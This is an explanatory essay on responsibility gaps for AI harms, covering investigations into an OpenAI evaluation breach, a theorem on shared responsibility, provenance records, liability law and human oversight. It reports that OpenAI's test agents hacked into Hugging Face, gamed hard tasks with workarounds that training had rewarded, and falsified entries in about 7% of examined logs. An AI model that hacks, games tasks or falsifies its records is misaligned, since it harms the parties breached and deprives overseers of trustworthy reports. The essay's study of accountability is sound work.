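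California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has stronger powers than a member of Congress who writes a letter. At the end of September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which can compel it to provide information. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said he wanted to determine whether OpenAI had failed in its duty to prevent cyberattacks, including during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Unlike the Australian committee that questioned OpenAI over Medicare, Bonta has authority in the company's home state and can take it to court there.

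A forum also has to rely on outside experts, and OpenAI had considerable influence over those who examined this case. It set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. METR stated that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR stood by those conclusions but admitted that, in some drafting decisions, it had considered the worry that companies might stop inviting outsiders in. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal sent OpenAI a separate letter asking about the restrictions on the investigators.

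The public accountability gap was narrower than in the Medicare case because several bodies asked questions and at least one could insist on answers. The gap will close only if one of them reaches a judgement and imposes consequences. In early October, California was still investigating.

### Whose job was it to prevent it?

The clearest gap in July was in active responsibility. People noticed the danger three times before the attack, but none of them stopped the tests for good. The on-call staff in June may have treated the activity as a security problem and looked for intruders, when the cause was the models OpenAI was testing. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson. In its plan, it promises to specify which teams must respond to a misbehaving model and who may pause or end a run, which suggests that not everyone knew this before.

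OpenAI had also long used AI to read the reasoning of agents that write code for its staff, but it monitored research runs like this one less closely, even though they needed it most. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the team would still have had to act on the alert, which it did not do in June.

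Nobody seems to have been overseeing the evaluation as a whole either. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI gave persistent agents a very long time to work on tasks that may have been impossible, inside a network with a weak point. It had also rewarded similar workarounds during training, apparently without noticing. Each of these conditions might have been harmless alone. Someone had to consider what the agents would do under all of these conditions together, and the public record does not show whether that was anyone's job.

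### A theorem about shared responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim in *The Accountability Horizon* that for some groups of people and AI agents, it is mathematically impossible to assign responsibility to individuals legitimately. In their example, hospital agents move ventilators to other patients against the doctors' protocol, and a patient dies. The doctor didn't make the decision, and the developer couldn't foresee it. Splitting responsibility into negligible shares would not satisfy anyone.

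The theorem sets four conditions for a legitimate assignment:

- Attributability: a participant bears responsibility only if it helped cause the outcome.
- Foreseeability bound: its share cannot exceed its ability to predict the outcome.
- Non-vacuity: for every type of outcome, at least one participant bears more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares add up to the whole, so no responsibility is left over.

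Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent with values of 0.8 and 0.7 has an autonomy of 0.56. The theorem also requires a feedback loop in which at least one person and one AI agent influence each other, directly or through others. If the smallest such loop has *n* participants and every agent's autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, no assignment can meet all four conditions. For a loop of two participants, the threshold is 0.5.

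Simple arithmetic shows roughly where this threshold comes from. Suppose that at an autonomy of 0.56, neither participant in a loop of two can foresee enough to bear more than 44% of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 88%. Completeness requires someone to bear the other 12%, but giving either participant more would break the foreseeability bound.

Although the paper uses the term "accountability", the theorem mainly concerns culpability, because it limits responsibility by what each participant caused and could foresee. It doesn't rule out someone giving the family reasons or a council questioning a vendor. A person can owe an explanation for something she couldn't have foreseen, as Kiener's lorry driver does. Whether someone ought to test the system next month also doesn't depend on how people divide responsibility for an earlier outcome.

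Completeness is the most doubtful of the conditions. It rules out blameless accidents like the sober driver's, so the theorem assumes what sceptics about culpability gaps deny. Blame also isn't a fixed quantity to be divided among people. If two engineers both knew about a fault and hid it, neither is half as guilty because the other hid it too.

The foreseeability bound is too strict if it refers to the exact outcome, because someone at OpenAI could have been careless without predicting it. Also, for most of the July attack, agents were responding to other agents rather than to people, so it isn't clear that the loop the theorem requires existed. The theorem may be valid, but it doesn't explain why it is hard to name a culprit at OpenAI. The missing facts about who decided what explain that better.

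Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their predictions on 3,000 simulated groups. This checks the mathematics, but it doesn't show that real groups behave like the model or that anyone could measure how independent a real agent's beliefs are. They also point out that oversight and audits can't remove the impossibility at a fixed level of autonomy. But an office that requires a person's approval for more actions lowers autonomy, which on their theory could bring the group back below the threshold.

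### Recording what every agent did

In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose, as a more practical remedy, that every system of agents keep provenance records. These should show where each action came from, what led to it, which party was behind the component that took it, and what each party knew or should have known before the harm. The system should produce the records while the agents are working, so that someone can step in before the damage becomes irreversible.

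They measure a party's causal contribution by comparing the chance of the harm as events unfolded with what it would have been without that party's relevant decisions. In the 50-step chain, making one step perfect would raise the success rate only from 60.5% to 61.1%, so each step seems to matter little. But if the records show that step 17 misread the family's income and the other 49 steps were right, correcting step 17 would have saved the payment, and the company that supplied that step made nearly the whole contribution. Without the records, the family would not know which of the fifty companies to ask.

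This doesn't make the company culpable. It could foresee the harm because it knew that its step failed once in a hundred times, but it may have taken every reasonable precaution and told the office about the error rate. Hu and colleagues' formula would still give it a large share of responsibility, because the formula is based on causation and foresight, not wrongdoing. The result is closer to Kiener's answerability than to blame. Hu and colleagues also accept that people, not software, have to judge what was foreseeable and what each party was obliged to do.

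Like Tibebu and Shemtaga, they want the shares to add up to one, but they assign whatever is left over to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through better standards or certification, and didn't. This avoids the contradiction in the theorem. The approach works less well for a real accident, in which no institution failed either.

To test whether records can warn of trouble early, researchers trained monitors on agents' logs from four benchmarks, including web browsing and computer terminal tasks. Each monitor read the beginning of a run and estimated how likely the run was to fail. All the trained monitors did better than chance, and most did substantially better than a language model without this training. In the web tasks, for example, one kind of badly chosen search typically appeared a quarter of the way through a run and carried a failure risk of about 51%.

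These results are preliminary, as Hu and colleagues say. A monitor that stopped every run after such a search would stop almost as many successful runs as failures. More importantly, the monitor predicts task failure, which is different from predicting harm or identifying who caused it. Hu and colleagues attributed the bad search to a developer who had not set proper limits, but this was their interpretation of the example, and they did not test it.

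In the Hugging Face case, investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, and without them nobody could have reconstructed how one agent's assignments reached hundreds of others. Good records help most with answerability, when someone is willing to explain but doesn't know what happened. They also give a forum evidence to examine, and they can show whether someone was at fault despite an apparent culpability gap.

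However, the records must be protected from the agents. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two findings are hard to reconcile without knowing whether they refer to the same logs. An outside investigator would need a copy of the records that agents can't alter, and preferably one that the company can't alter either.

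Even perfect records wouldn't have made anyone stop the evaluation. On 27 June, responders had enough evidence to connect the alert with the agents' message board, but the evaluation continued. Records can close an active responsibility gap only if someone has the job of reading them and the authority to stop the evaluation.

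## What do liability, compensation and volunteering to take responsibility achieve?

The family might learn from good records which of the fifty companies supplied the faulty step, but by then they could owe their landlord several months' rent. A court can often decide who must pay that money without deciding whether anybody deserves blame.

### Who pays, who is punished and who deserves blame

After the Tempe crash, Uber paid, settling with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks on terms that neither side disclosed. But the criminal courts punished only Rafaela Vasquez, although people at Uber may have deserved some of the blame too.

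The law often deliberately separates payment from blame. An employer usually has to pay for the harm a careless employee does at work, even if it chose and supervised the employee well, because the employee could rarely afford to pay. Punishment is harder to separate from blame because most people think it unjust to punish someone who did nothing wrong. Criminal courts therefore normally require proof of a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act.

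### Negligence, strict liability and no-fault compensation

To win a negligence claim, the family has to show that the office or the vendor owed it a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable organisation, and caused it a loss as a result. If the office never asked how old the register was, the family has a decent argument. If the tax authority sent a false figure that no reasonable check would have caught, nobody was negligent and the claim fails. The family could still appeal against the decision and recover the missed payments, but probably not the late fees or the interest on a loan. Courts in many countries are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss.

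Under strict liability, the family gets its money even if everyone was careful. A city could, for example, make its housing office pay for every loss that a wrongly stopped payment causes. The office would then have to pay even when the loss resulted from the tax authority's false figure.

No-fault compensation doesn't require a defendant. Under New Zealand's scheme, in place since 1974, a public body pays people who suffer accidental injuries, and they generally can't also sue for compensation. In the housing case, suppose 40 families a year wrongly lose their payments, at a loss of €1,500 each, or €60,000 in total. If the agents close 600 files a day, or about 150,000 a year, a levy of 40 cents per file would cover this. A family would only have to show that it had qualified all along. But nobody would have to find out why the payment stopped, and the same entry could stop it again the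 next year.

People who sue often want more than money. In 1994 Charles Vincent and colleagues published a survey of 227 British patients and relatives who were taking legal action over medical care. Besides compensation, these people wanted to get an explanation, to have the staff or the hospital account for what had happened, and to prevent it from happening to others. In New Zealand, patients can get compensation from one body and answers through another, the Health and Disability Commissioner, which investigates complaints about care.

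### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software, including AI systems that customers use online. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into their own law by that date. If a member state is late, its courts generally can't apply the directive against a private company, and claimants may have to rely on older national rules.

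An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. Matthias's lift manufacturer could therefore hardly defend itself by saying that errors are part of how the lifts learn.

The directive also makes the problem of many hands less of an obstacle to compensation. If a diagnostic system misses a tumour because of a fault in a model supplied by another company, the patient can claim the full amount from either the system's manufacturer or the model's supplier, and the two companies can then argue about who should pay. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. The evidence may give the patient some of the explanation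 she couldn't get from her doctor, but only if she sues, and a settlement may include a confidentiality agreement.

The family in the housing case would probably get nothing under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses such as losing rent support. Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this defence for some products. So a patient may go uncompensated when a machine's makers could not have known it was dangerous, which is the case that best supports the idea of a culpability gap.

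The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, might have helped the family more. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. It would have covered any kind of damage that national law recognises. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year. The family would still have to prove under national law that somebody's carelessness led to the low score.

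### Can the software be the one that owes the money?

Air Canada once argued that the chatbot on its website was in effect a separate entity responsible for its own answers. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that a passenger could buy a full-price ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. As Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) recounts, the airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused the refund. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia treated the chatbot as part of the website and held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the information was accurate.

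The tribunal awarded Moffatt only about C$800, and its decision does not bind other courts. The tribunal didn't identify any employee who had been careless. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so Moffatt got the money without learning why the chatbot had given that answer.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", liable for the damage they caused. Somebody would first have to give such a person money or insurance. Suppose the vendor puts €10,000 into an account for the scoring agent, and the law makes only the agent liable. If forty families each claim €1,500, the account can pay only six of them in full. Compulsory insurance for the vendor could cover all forty claims without making the agent a legal person.

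Companies are legal persons too, but they have directors and employees who can give reasons and change how the company behaves. The European Parliament said in 2020 that there was no need to give AI systems legal personality.

### When nobody intended the crime

If a user tells an AI agent to break into a bank's computers, it is easy to hold her criminally liable. She intended the break-in and used the agent as a tool, much as a thief might send a child through a window. Liability is harder to establish if she only asked the agent to make money and it chose hacking by itself. The agent did the forbidden thing but can't have a guilty mind, and the user never considered a break-in.

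The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know its agent was breaking into computers.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The bill would also apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage by hacking. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop these developers and operators.

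The rule for developers makes sense as a way of handling intent, because it looks at an earlier decision that a person did make. It resembles the way Veluwenkamp and Hindriks trace indirect blame. OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that its agents could hack in July, since it was measuring how well they did it, so a trial under such a law would mostly have been about its safeguards. (The US Constitution bars retroactive criminal laws, so the bill could not lead to punishment for the July break-in.)

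The rule for operators is odder because that summary treats the agent as the reckless party. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk, so this brings back the question of the machine's state of mind. Hawley described the rule more clearly in an op-ed quoted by MeriTalk, where he wrote that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way".

"Had reason to know" also covers people who overlooked a danger they should have noticed. They may deserve some blame, but Murphy has said he wants the heads of big AI companies to face prison, which is a heavy penalty for an oversight. If a court punished an executive mainly because the damage was large, the sentence would satisfy the desire for retribution that Danaher describes without showing that she deserved to be punished.

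Congress had not passed the bill by early November. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Senator Mark Warner's similarly named AI AGENT Act, discussed by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), is a separate bill. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat has also circulated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers.

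Meanwhile, plaintiffs are using existing law. Dickinson Wright describes a suit against OpenAI by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology under California's computer-crime statute. The company's lack of knowledge may again be a problem in that case. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. He wants a court to bar the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. Such an order would give OpenAI a specific duty for the future, though it would not compensate anyone for past harm.

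### Contracts that pass on the cost

Legislators are considering making developers pay, but developers have been writing contracts that make their customers pay instead. Meta drafted new commercial terms that would have made business customers "solely responsible" for the risks of its AI features. Southern (2026) reported in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* that Meta paused the terms shortly before they were due to take effect on 20 November.

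But under Meta's separate terms for its business agents, described in National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, customers must indemnify the company, covering its costs if someone brings a claim over their use of an agent. OpenAI's revised terms for its ChatGPT Business Hub release the company from claims arising from a customer's own business agent, according to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*. Anthropic makes individual users responsible for "all Actions" its services take on their behalf.

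British suppliers do much the same. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* says that a supplier may have to develop an agent with reasonable care and skill but usually won't guarantee its accuracy, and that contracts tend to put the risk of bad output on the customer.

Such a clause between the vendor and the housing office would not bind the family, which never signed it. The EU's directive also prevents manufacturers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. But the contract can still determine who ultimately pays, and that may be the customer, who usually knows least about how the model works. A large city could refuse to sign until the vendor showed its test results, but a shop with a page on a social network has to accept the terms or leave.

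### Does the prospect of paying make developers careful?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules are enough to deal with responsibility gaps. They think lawyers who propose stricter liability or electronic personhood may underestimate the importance of human moral responsibility, or recognise it without saying how moral and social practices should change. Insurance payouts serve only some of the functions that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute to blame: expressing the feelings of people who have suffered a wrong, strengthening commitment to shared norms, discouraging bad behaviour and compensating victims, at least symbolically.

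A payment can even weaken a norm. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy, and they kept coming late after the centres dropped the fine. The fine was small, though, so the finding may not apply to damages for a hacked hospital, which would be large.

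The usual argument for liability is that people take more care when carelessness costs them money. Hawley predicted at the September hearing that AI companies would give more attention to how they train their models if they knew they would be liable. Suppose a monthly check of the register costs the housing office €30,000 a year and would prevent all 40 wrongful stops, which cost the families €60,000. If the office has to pay for those losses, it saves €30,000 by checking. But if only one family in four claims, the office expects to pay €15,000, which is less than the cost of checking. A court would have to award more than twice the actual loss to make checking worthwhile again. Many families will not claim, because nobody told them the entry was wrong, so an answerability gap makes liability less effective.

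The type of liability also matters. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that negligence rules encourage people to be careful in what they do, but not to do less of it. An office that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the remaining errors, however many letters it sends. Under strict liability, it pays for those errors too, so it has a reason to consider whether agents should send the letters at all. Matthias's critics think this earlier decision matters most.

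Most of the evidence on the effects of liability comes from outside AI, and it is mixed. Several American states replaced some lawsuits over car accidents with no-fault insurance. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss found in 2001 that this change raised the rate of fatal accidents, but a RAND study by David Loughran the same year found no such effect. Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that American manufacturers with higher expected liability costs spent more on research and development, except where those costs were very high. That counts somewhat against the worry that liability always stifles innovation. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), an article in the magazine Reason, presents Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act as a threat to innovation. The bill would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for failing to exercise reasonable care.

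For AI developers, the only evidence comes from individual cases. In November 2025, the chatbot company Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations, about a year after a mother sued it over her son's death and six months after a federal court let her product liability claims go forward. The ban looks like a response to the lawsuit, but regulators and journalists were also pressing the company. The new contract terms are also a response to legal risk, but they don't make any model safer.

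| Measure | Culpability gap | Answerability gap | Public accountability gap | Active responsibility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence claim | Leaves it, but the evidence may reveal a culprit | Narrows it if the case forces disclosure | Narrows it for one dispute, unless the parties settle | Narrows it if the expected damages exceed the cost of care |
| Strict liability | Leaves it | Narrows it if courts can order disclosure | Leaves most of it, since the court need not judge anyone's conduct | Narrows it, including for the decision to use AI at all |
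| No-fault fund | Leaves it | Leaves it, unless another body investigates | Leaves it | Leaves it, unless the levy rises with the number of errors |
| Electronic personhood | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it | May widen it, because the people behind the system pay less |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Leaves it, but could punish people who are already to blame | Narrows it if a case produces evidence | Narrows it for hacking, if it passes | Narrows it for hacking, if it passes |
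| Contract that shifts the cost to customers | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it | May widen it for the developer and narrow it for the customer |

Liability, compensation and volunteering to take responsibility don't close a culpability gap, because a court can make someone pay or send her to prison but can't make her deserve blame.

### Taking responsibility at will

Some philosophers think people can fill the gap by volunteering. In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a military commander should agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon does under her command. This would at least give her a strong reason to be careful. But if she does everything right and the weapon still kills civilians, her promise doesn't make her guilty, just as agreeing to serve her brother's prison sentence for theft wouldn't make her guilty of the theft.

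Kiener rejects this proposal in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022) and argues that people can take on answerability instead. He compares this to consent. A patient changes what the surgeon may do just by agreeing to an operation. Similarly, a person who says "I will answer for this system" gives the people it harms a new right to demand an explanation from her. She can do this before or after the harm happens.

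If the city's head of housing makes such a promise to every family that gets a letter, she can no longer reply that the agents belong to the vendor. Her promise closes the part of the answerability gap that comes from a missing obligation, though she may still be unable to find out what the agents did. It also makes it easier to choose among the many people whom Kiener considers answerable, because asking the one who volunteered is not arbitrary.

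If she promises before the system goes into use, she also has a reason to check the register, so the active responsibility gap may narrow. The council gains less, because her promise gives it no power to question the vendor. It also matters who volunteers, because a junior press officer could make the same promise without having the facts or the authority to change anything.

### Sharing responsibility for medical AI

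Benjamin Lang, Sven Nyholm and Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby defend a shared version in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*. They imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant, while an AI system with a better record than his is highly confident that it is benign. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

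One reply is that the system met the accepted standard, so nobody did anything wrong. A factory may be allowed 2.5% defective goods per batch, and a hospital could likewise accept a 2.5% misdiagnosis rate. Another reply is that the radiologist chose to rely on the system and is as responsible as if he had made the diagnosis himself. Lang and his co-authors accept neither reply. They want clinicians, hospitals, programmers and the programmers' companies each to take on some moral responsibility for the death, although none of them is strictly speaking to blame.

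They call this "forced supererogation", Shlomo Cohen's term for a situation in which a person must either do more than her duty or do something wrong for which she can't be blamed. The term sounds contradictory because a supererogatory act goes beyond what duty requires. If the radiologist's hospital refuses to take on any responsibility, then, it acts wrongly, but the widow can't blame it, and she may wonder how it helps her that the refusal was wrong.

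The proposal matters more before anyone uses the system. Lang and his co-authors conclude that opaque medical AI is permissible if the people behind it take on this responsibility, so a hospital has a reason not to buy from a company that won't. They leave open whether the approach would suit other fields. If four parties each accept part of the responsibility, though, they could send the widow from one to the next. It would help if one of them also agreed to be the one she can ask, as Kiener suggests.

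A company can announce that it takes full responsibility for a mistake without explaining what happened. The University of Michigan's hospitals went further in the early 2000s. They began to investigate medical errors themselves, tell patients what they had found, and apologise and offer compensation where the care had been at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits and lawsuits from about 2.1 to 0.75. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so some of the decline may have had other causes, but it suggests that a hospital can explain its mistakes without causing a surge in lawsuits. To do the same for an AI system's mistake, the hospital would need a contract that lets it see the vendor's records and show them to the patient.

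## Can one arrangement close all four gaps, and should every gap be closed?

The Michigan hospitals' policy narrowed several gaps, but it helped patients only after something had gone wrong. The best-known attempt to prevent all four gaps is meaningful human control, the design aim that a system of people and machines responds to the right human reasons and matches human capacities. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans should keep control but disagreed about what would make it meaningful. For example, a soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has some control over a weapon, but not meaningful control.

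### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, which they adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility. According to that theory, a person is responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. Good results alone don't meet this requirement. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a program on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The program learned to detect snow, so it would label a husky in the snow a wolf. The housing agents similarly rely on a register entry, which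 usually matches a family's income but sometimes doesn't.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that the condition applies to people and machines together, so the software doesn't have to do all the responding. If an employee phoned each family before the agents stopped its payment, the office might meet the condition without changing the agents.

Tracing requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing or using the system both understands its abilities and limits and recognises that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does. Suppose the vendor's engineer knows that the score's accuracy depends on the register's, but thinks that checking the data is the office's job. The head of the office accepts that she will have to answer for the letters, but believes the score is far more reliable than it is. Neither of them meets the condition, because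 the same person must have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

A system can be under meaningful human control without a person approving its every action. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci allow that a self-driving car could remain under such control without supervision, for example in a dedicated lane with signs it can read. Such control also does not make a system good, since a commander can have it over a weapon he deliberately uses for an unlawful attack.

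### Testing the claim on the housing case

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci claim that the two conditions help with all four forms of responsibility, although they present this as a sketch for later work.

For culpability, tracking starts with a map of everyone whose plans influence the system. In the Tempe crash, the map includes Uber, which wanted to test unfinished features on public roads, and the Arizona authorities, who wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think it fair to attribute some culpability to both, at least at first sight. The map is useful because the prosecution looked mainly at who was sitting in the car, but people can influence an outcome without doing anything wrong. In the housing case, the map would include the council that set the budget and the company behind the model. Adding more contributors could make the problem of many hands worse.

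Tracing helps more here, because it removes excuses. If someone in the office knew that old entries made the score unreliable and that dealing with this was her job, she can't plead ignorance when the letter goes out. But even if the office fully meets both conditions, nobody is to blame for the letter that followed the tax authority's false figure.

Tracing only partly helps with answerability, because a person who understands the system in general may not know what happened to one family's file. She may also work for the vendor and never speak to the family. The answerability gap closes only if she takes the family's call herself or briefs the clerk who does.

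Public accountability benefits least from tracing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want public officials, not only IT experts and private companies, to be able and motivated to explain how their institution behaves. This would help the head of the office when the council questions her, but not a council that lacks the power to question or penalise the vendor. Tracing concerns the people who design and use the system rather than the forum that judges them.

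The arrangement fits active responsibility best, since the tracing condition nearly repeats the definition of active responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that people need opportunity as well as knowledge, capacity and motivation. The reviewer with 42 seconds for each file has no such opportunity, so to meet the condition her office would have to give her fewer files. The EU's legal oversight duties leave open whether it must do so.

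### Measuring control

An office could test tracking fairly directly by planting an outdated entry in each of 200 files of families that qualify, then counting the letters that go out. If 30 go out, the system has failed to respond to the right fact in 15% of these cases. The definition doesn't set an acceptable failure rate, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

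It is also unclear which reasons count. The manager may want to cut spending by 5%, although she ought to be guided by whether each family qualifies. Agents could respond perfectly to her aim but badly to the families' entitlements. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) set out to remove an ambiguity from existing formulations so that designers could apply them more easily.

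Tracing is harder to test. An exam can show whether an overseer understands the score, but her motivation may become clear only under pressure, such as when her manager wants the letters sent by Friday. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list meaningful human control as one way to close a control gap. They also recommend safety barriers, which depend less on anyone being alert at the time.

### Moral crumple zones

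An office could do little and still comply with tracing. It could send a junior employee on a course and have her sign a statement that she understands the agents and accepts her role, but give her no power to stop a letter. If something went wrong, her signature would make her the obvious person to blame.

Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots kept the plane in a stall. Much of the press coverage focused on their errors, although automation had left pilots with little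 practice at flying by hand at that altitude.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Elish and intend tracing to prevent this kind of scapegoating. On their account, the junior employee doesn't meet the condition, because she lacks the capacity to carry out her role. The objection is therefore mostly about how organisations will apply the condition. An organisation can easily show an inspector a course certificate, but finding out whether anyone would really let a junior employee stop the letters takes some effort. In 2023 Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to make the account easier to apply by listing four properties of a system under meaningful human control. One is that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system.

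### How well do people oversee AI decisions?

Even an overseer with knowledge and authority may not catch mistakes. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
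|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of them were free to ignore the suggestion. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong.

Training people to use AI may not be enough either. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Every doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. The trial was small and had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may still have helped.

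Two other experiments are closer to the housing office's work. In one, reported by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In the other, published by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in 2022, 181 recruiters each assessed 44 job applications. Recruiters who received recommendations from a better AI system put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with a worse one. So if the vendor improves the agents, the person checking them may check them less well.

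Adding a second reviewer can let more bad entries through if each reviewer relaxes because the other is there. If one reviewer catches 80% of the bad entries, two who work independently and just as carefully should catch 96%, because both would have to miss an entry for it to get through. But if each relaxes and catches only 50%, together they catch 75%, fewer than one careful reviewer would alone. Dietlind Helene Cymek found in 2018 that people monitored an automated process less when they shared the task with someone else. In 2023 she and her colleagues asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half saw boards that a robot had already inspected. Towards the end, people working alone found 4.2 defects on average and the others found 3.3, even though both groups spent about the same time looking.

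Oversight can still be useful. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to gain where the people were better than the AI to begin with. The housing office should therefore plant some errors and measure how many its own reviewers catch. The results would also help it judge blame, because it is hard to blame a reviewer for missing an entry that four out of five trained people would have missed.

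### A named owner for every agent

Many organisations now want to name a human owner for every AI agent. Microsoft's Entra software, which manages agents' identities, distinguishes an owner, who looks after the technical side, from a sponsor, who is accountable for the agent's purpose. Naming an owner or sponsor is a practical and less demanding version of tracing, since a name in a register doesn't show that the person understands the agent.

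Naming an owner helps most with answerability, much as having an official volunteer to answer does. The family and the clerk would know whom to ask, but the owner would still need the records and permission to share them.

Giving each agent an owner also gives someone the job of taking care, provided she has time. An employee who owns 400 agents and works 35 hours a week has just over five minutes a week for each. Even if every agent in a long chain has an owner, there might be nobody who owns the result. The council can call the owner as a witness, but it gains no new power over the vendor.

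Naming someone as responsible does not make them deserve blame. Da Silva (2024), in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, argues that before anyone takes on responsibility that nobody strictly has, there must be reasons to call on that particular person. In one of Da Silva's cases, several teams build a diagnostic tool and must name someone to be responsible for its errors before they can get a licence. A lottery picks one team to make the choice, and that team votes for its least popular member. He did little of the work but now faces moral sanction and legal liability for all the misdiagnoses. A register of owners could easily include many people chosen for similarly poor reasons.

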